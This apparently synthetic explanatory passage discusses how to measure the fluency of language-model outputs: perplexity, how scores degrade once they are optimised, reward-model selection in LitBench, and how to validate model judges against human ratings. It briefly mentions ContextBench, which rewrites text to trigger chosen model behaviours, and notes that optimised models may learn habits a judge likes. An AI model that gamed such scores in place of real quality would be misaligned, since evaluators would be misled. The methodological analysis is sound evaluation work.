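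Earlier evidence was more encouraging. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested methods for rewriting a passage so that it triggers a chosen behaviour in a language model but still reads naturally. They measured fluency by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. On a subset of examples, its fluency ranking matched human ratings with a correlation of 0.94.

The two results are compatible. Some of the methods in *ContextBench* produced ordinary prose, while one wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Almost any sensible measure can distinguish that sentence from normal English. Texts from a chat model before and after light training are much closer together, and a correlation measured on a wide range of texts is weak evidence that a measure can separate similar ones. Graham and colleagues also knew that text with very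 low cross-entropy is often repetitive, so they compared methods only on outputs within the range typical of human writing.

### When the score has been a target

Some methods in *ContextBench* search directly for text with low cross-entropy. For these methods, low cross-entropy partly shows that the search worked, so it is weaker evidence of fluency than the same value for text that was not optimised for it.

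Suppose an automatic score is the sum of a text's true fluency and an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Across ordinary texts, the score and true fluency have a correlation of 0.71. If a program writes 1,000 texts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 4.6 points above the mean. Half of this difference comes from fluency and half from error, because choosing the highest score selects for both equally.

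This assumes that the errors follow the same pattern in extreme texts as in ordinary ones. Harder optimisation can produce texts like the loop of common tokens, where the score is almost all error. Something similar happened in Icelandic, where training against one parser raised the share of texts that parser accepted but lowered the share that an independent parser accepted.

The reward model in *LitBench* agreed with Reddit votes on 78% of pairs of human-written stories. Fein and colleagues then had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and the worst. The 46 crowdworkers who compared them preferred the reward model's favourite only 56.4% of the time, though the two should have been easy to tell apart. Selection may not fully explain the drop, because the reward model was trained on human-written stories and was now judging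 machine-written ones.

Developers can optimise a score without intending to. The usual KL penalty keeps the optimised model's text probable under the base model, so low perplexity under the base model partly results from the training. Developers who train five versions and release the one with the best fluency score have also optimised that score, if only slightly. The fluency scorer in the Norwegian study is better evidence in this respect, because it wasn't part of the reward.

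### Model judges and the checks they need

Language models that compare texts directly have an advantage over perplexity because developers can ask them to judge fluency itself. Besides the loop, Franca and Tong built three generators of gibberish, and three of their four model judges placed all four generators below every trained model. Such judges are also cheap enough to run on tens of thousands of outputs, which makes them well suited to finding rare failures.

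The evidence that these judges agree with people on better text is thin. Franca and Tong had nine people compare the first 35 words of texts from the twelve trained models and from real web pages, and choose the more fluent and coherent text in each pair. Over 300 comparisons, the human ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.67 with Nemotron's. The correlation with another judge, MiniMax-M3, was negligible because that judge often called both texts poor and declared a tie. With only twelve models, the true correlation for Nemotron could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9. People also ranked real web text below text from two of the models, which suggests that 35 words were too few or the ratings too noisy.

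The check also doesn't show that Nemotron is better than perplexity at ranking trained models. On the same twelve models, perplexity's correlation with the human ranking is 0.66, about the same as Nemotron's. Without CoBit-M, the correlation rises to 0.89 for perplexity and 0.77 for Nemotron. Both measures overrated the model whose outputs were most alike. Nemotron did clearly better only on the gibberish, which no people rated, though few would dispute its verdict there.

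Model judges are also least reliable when the difference is small. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the same summary as the human annotator in 81% of pairs where the annotator was sure, but in only 61% where the annotator thought one summary was "possibly" better. Its answers could also change when the order of the summaries was reversed. Newer models may do better, but other people might not have agreed with the unsure annotators much more often than GPT-4 did.

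A team that wants to use a model judge should validate it on texts from the two models it is comparing, with the same prompts and the same question. It also has to check whether the judge's errors favour one model, because a judge that usually agrees with people can still reverse the result. Suppose people prefer the base model on 55 of 100 items and the judge agrees with them on 85 of the 100. If people preferred the base model on all 15 of the other items, the judge will give it only 40 wins.

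It can also use the human judgements to correct the judge's win rate for this bias, but the correction limits how much work the judge can save. Suppose the judge has labelled a very large number of items, people have labelled $n$ of them, and people and judge each choose the two models about equally often. If they agree on a share $a$ of the items, the combined estimate is at best as precise as

$$\frac{n}{1-(2a-1)^2}$$

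human judgements. With 500 human judgements and 95% agreement, this comes to about 2,600. With 80% agreement it is about 780, and with 65% only about 550. Two people often agree on only 60–75% of pairs, so when the texts are similar, a model judge will rarely save much human work on the final comparison. It is more useful for screening outputs and for discarding clearly bad versions during development. The team should also repeat the human check after each round of optimisation, using a judge that supplied none of the rewards, because a model may have learned habits that the judge likes and readers don't.
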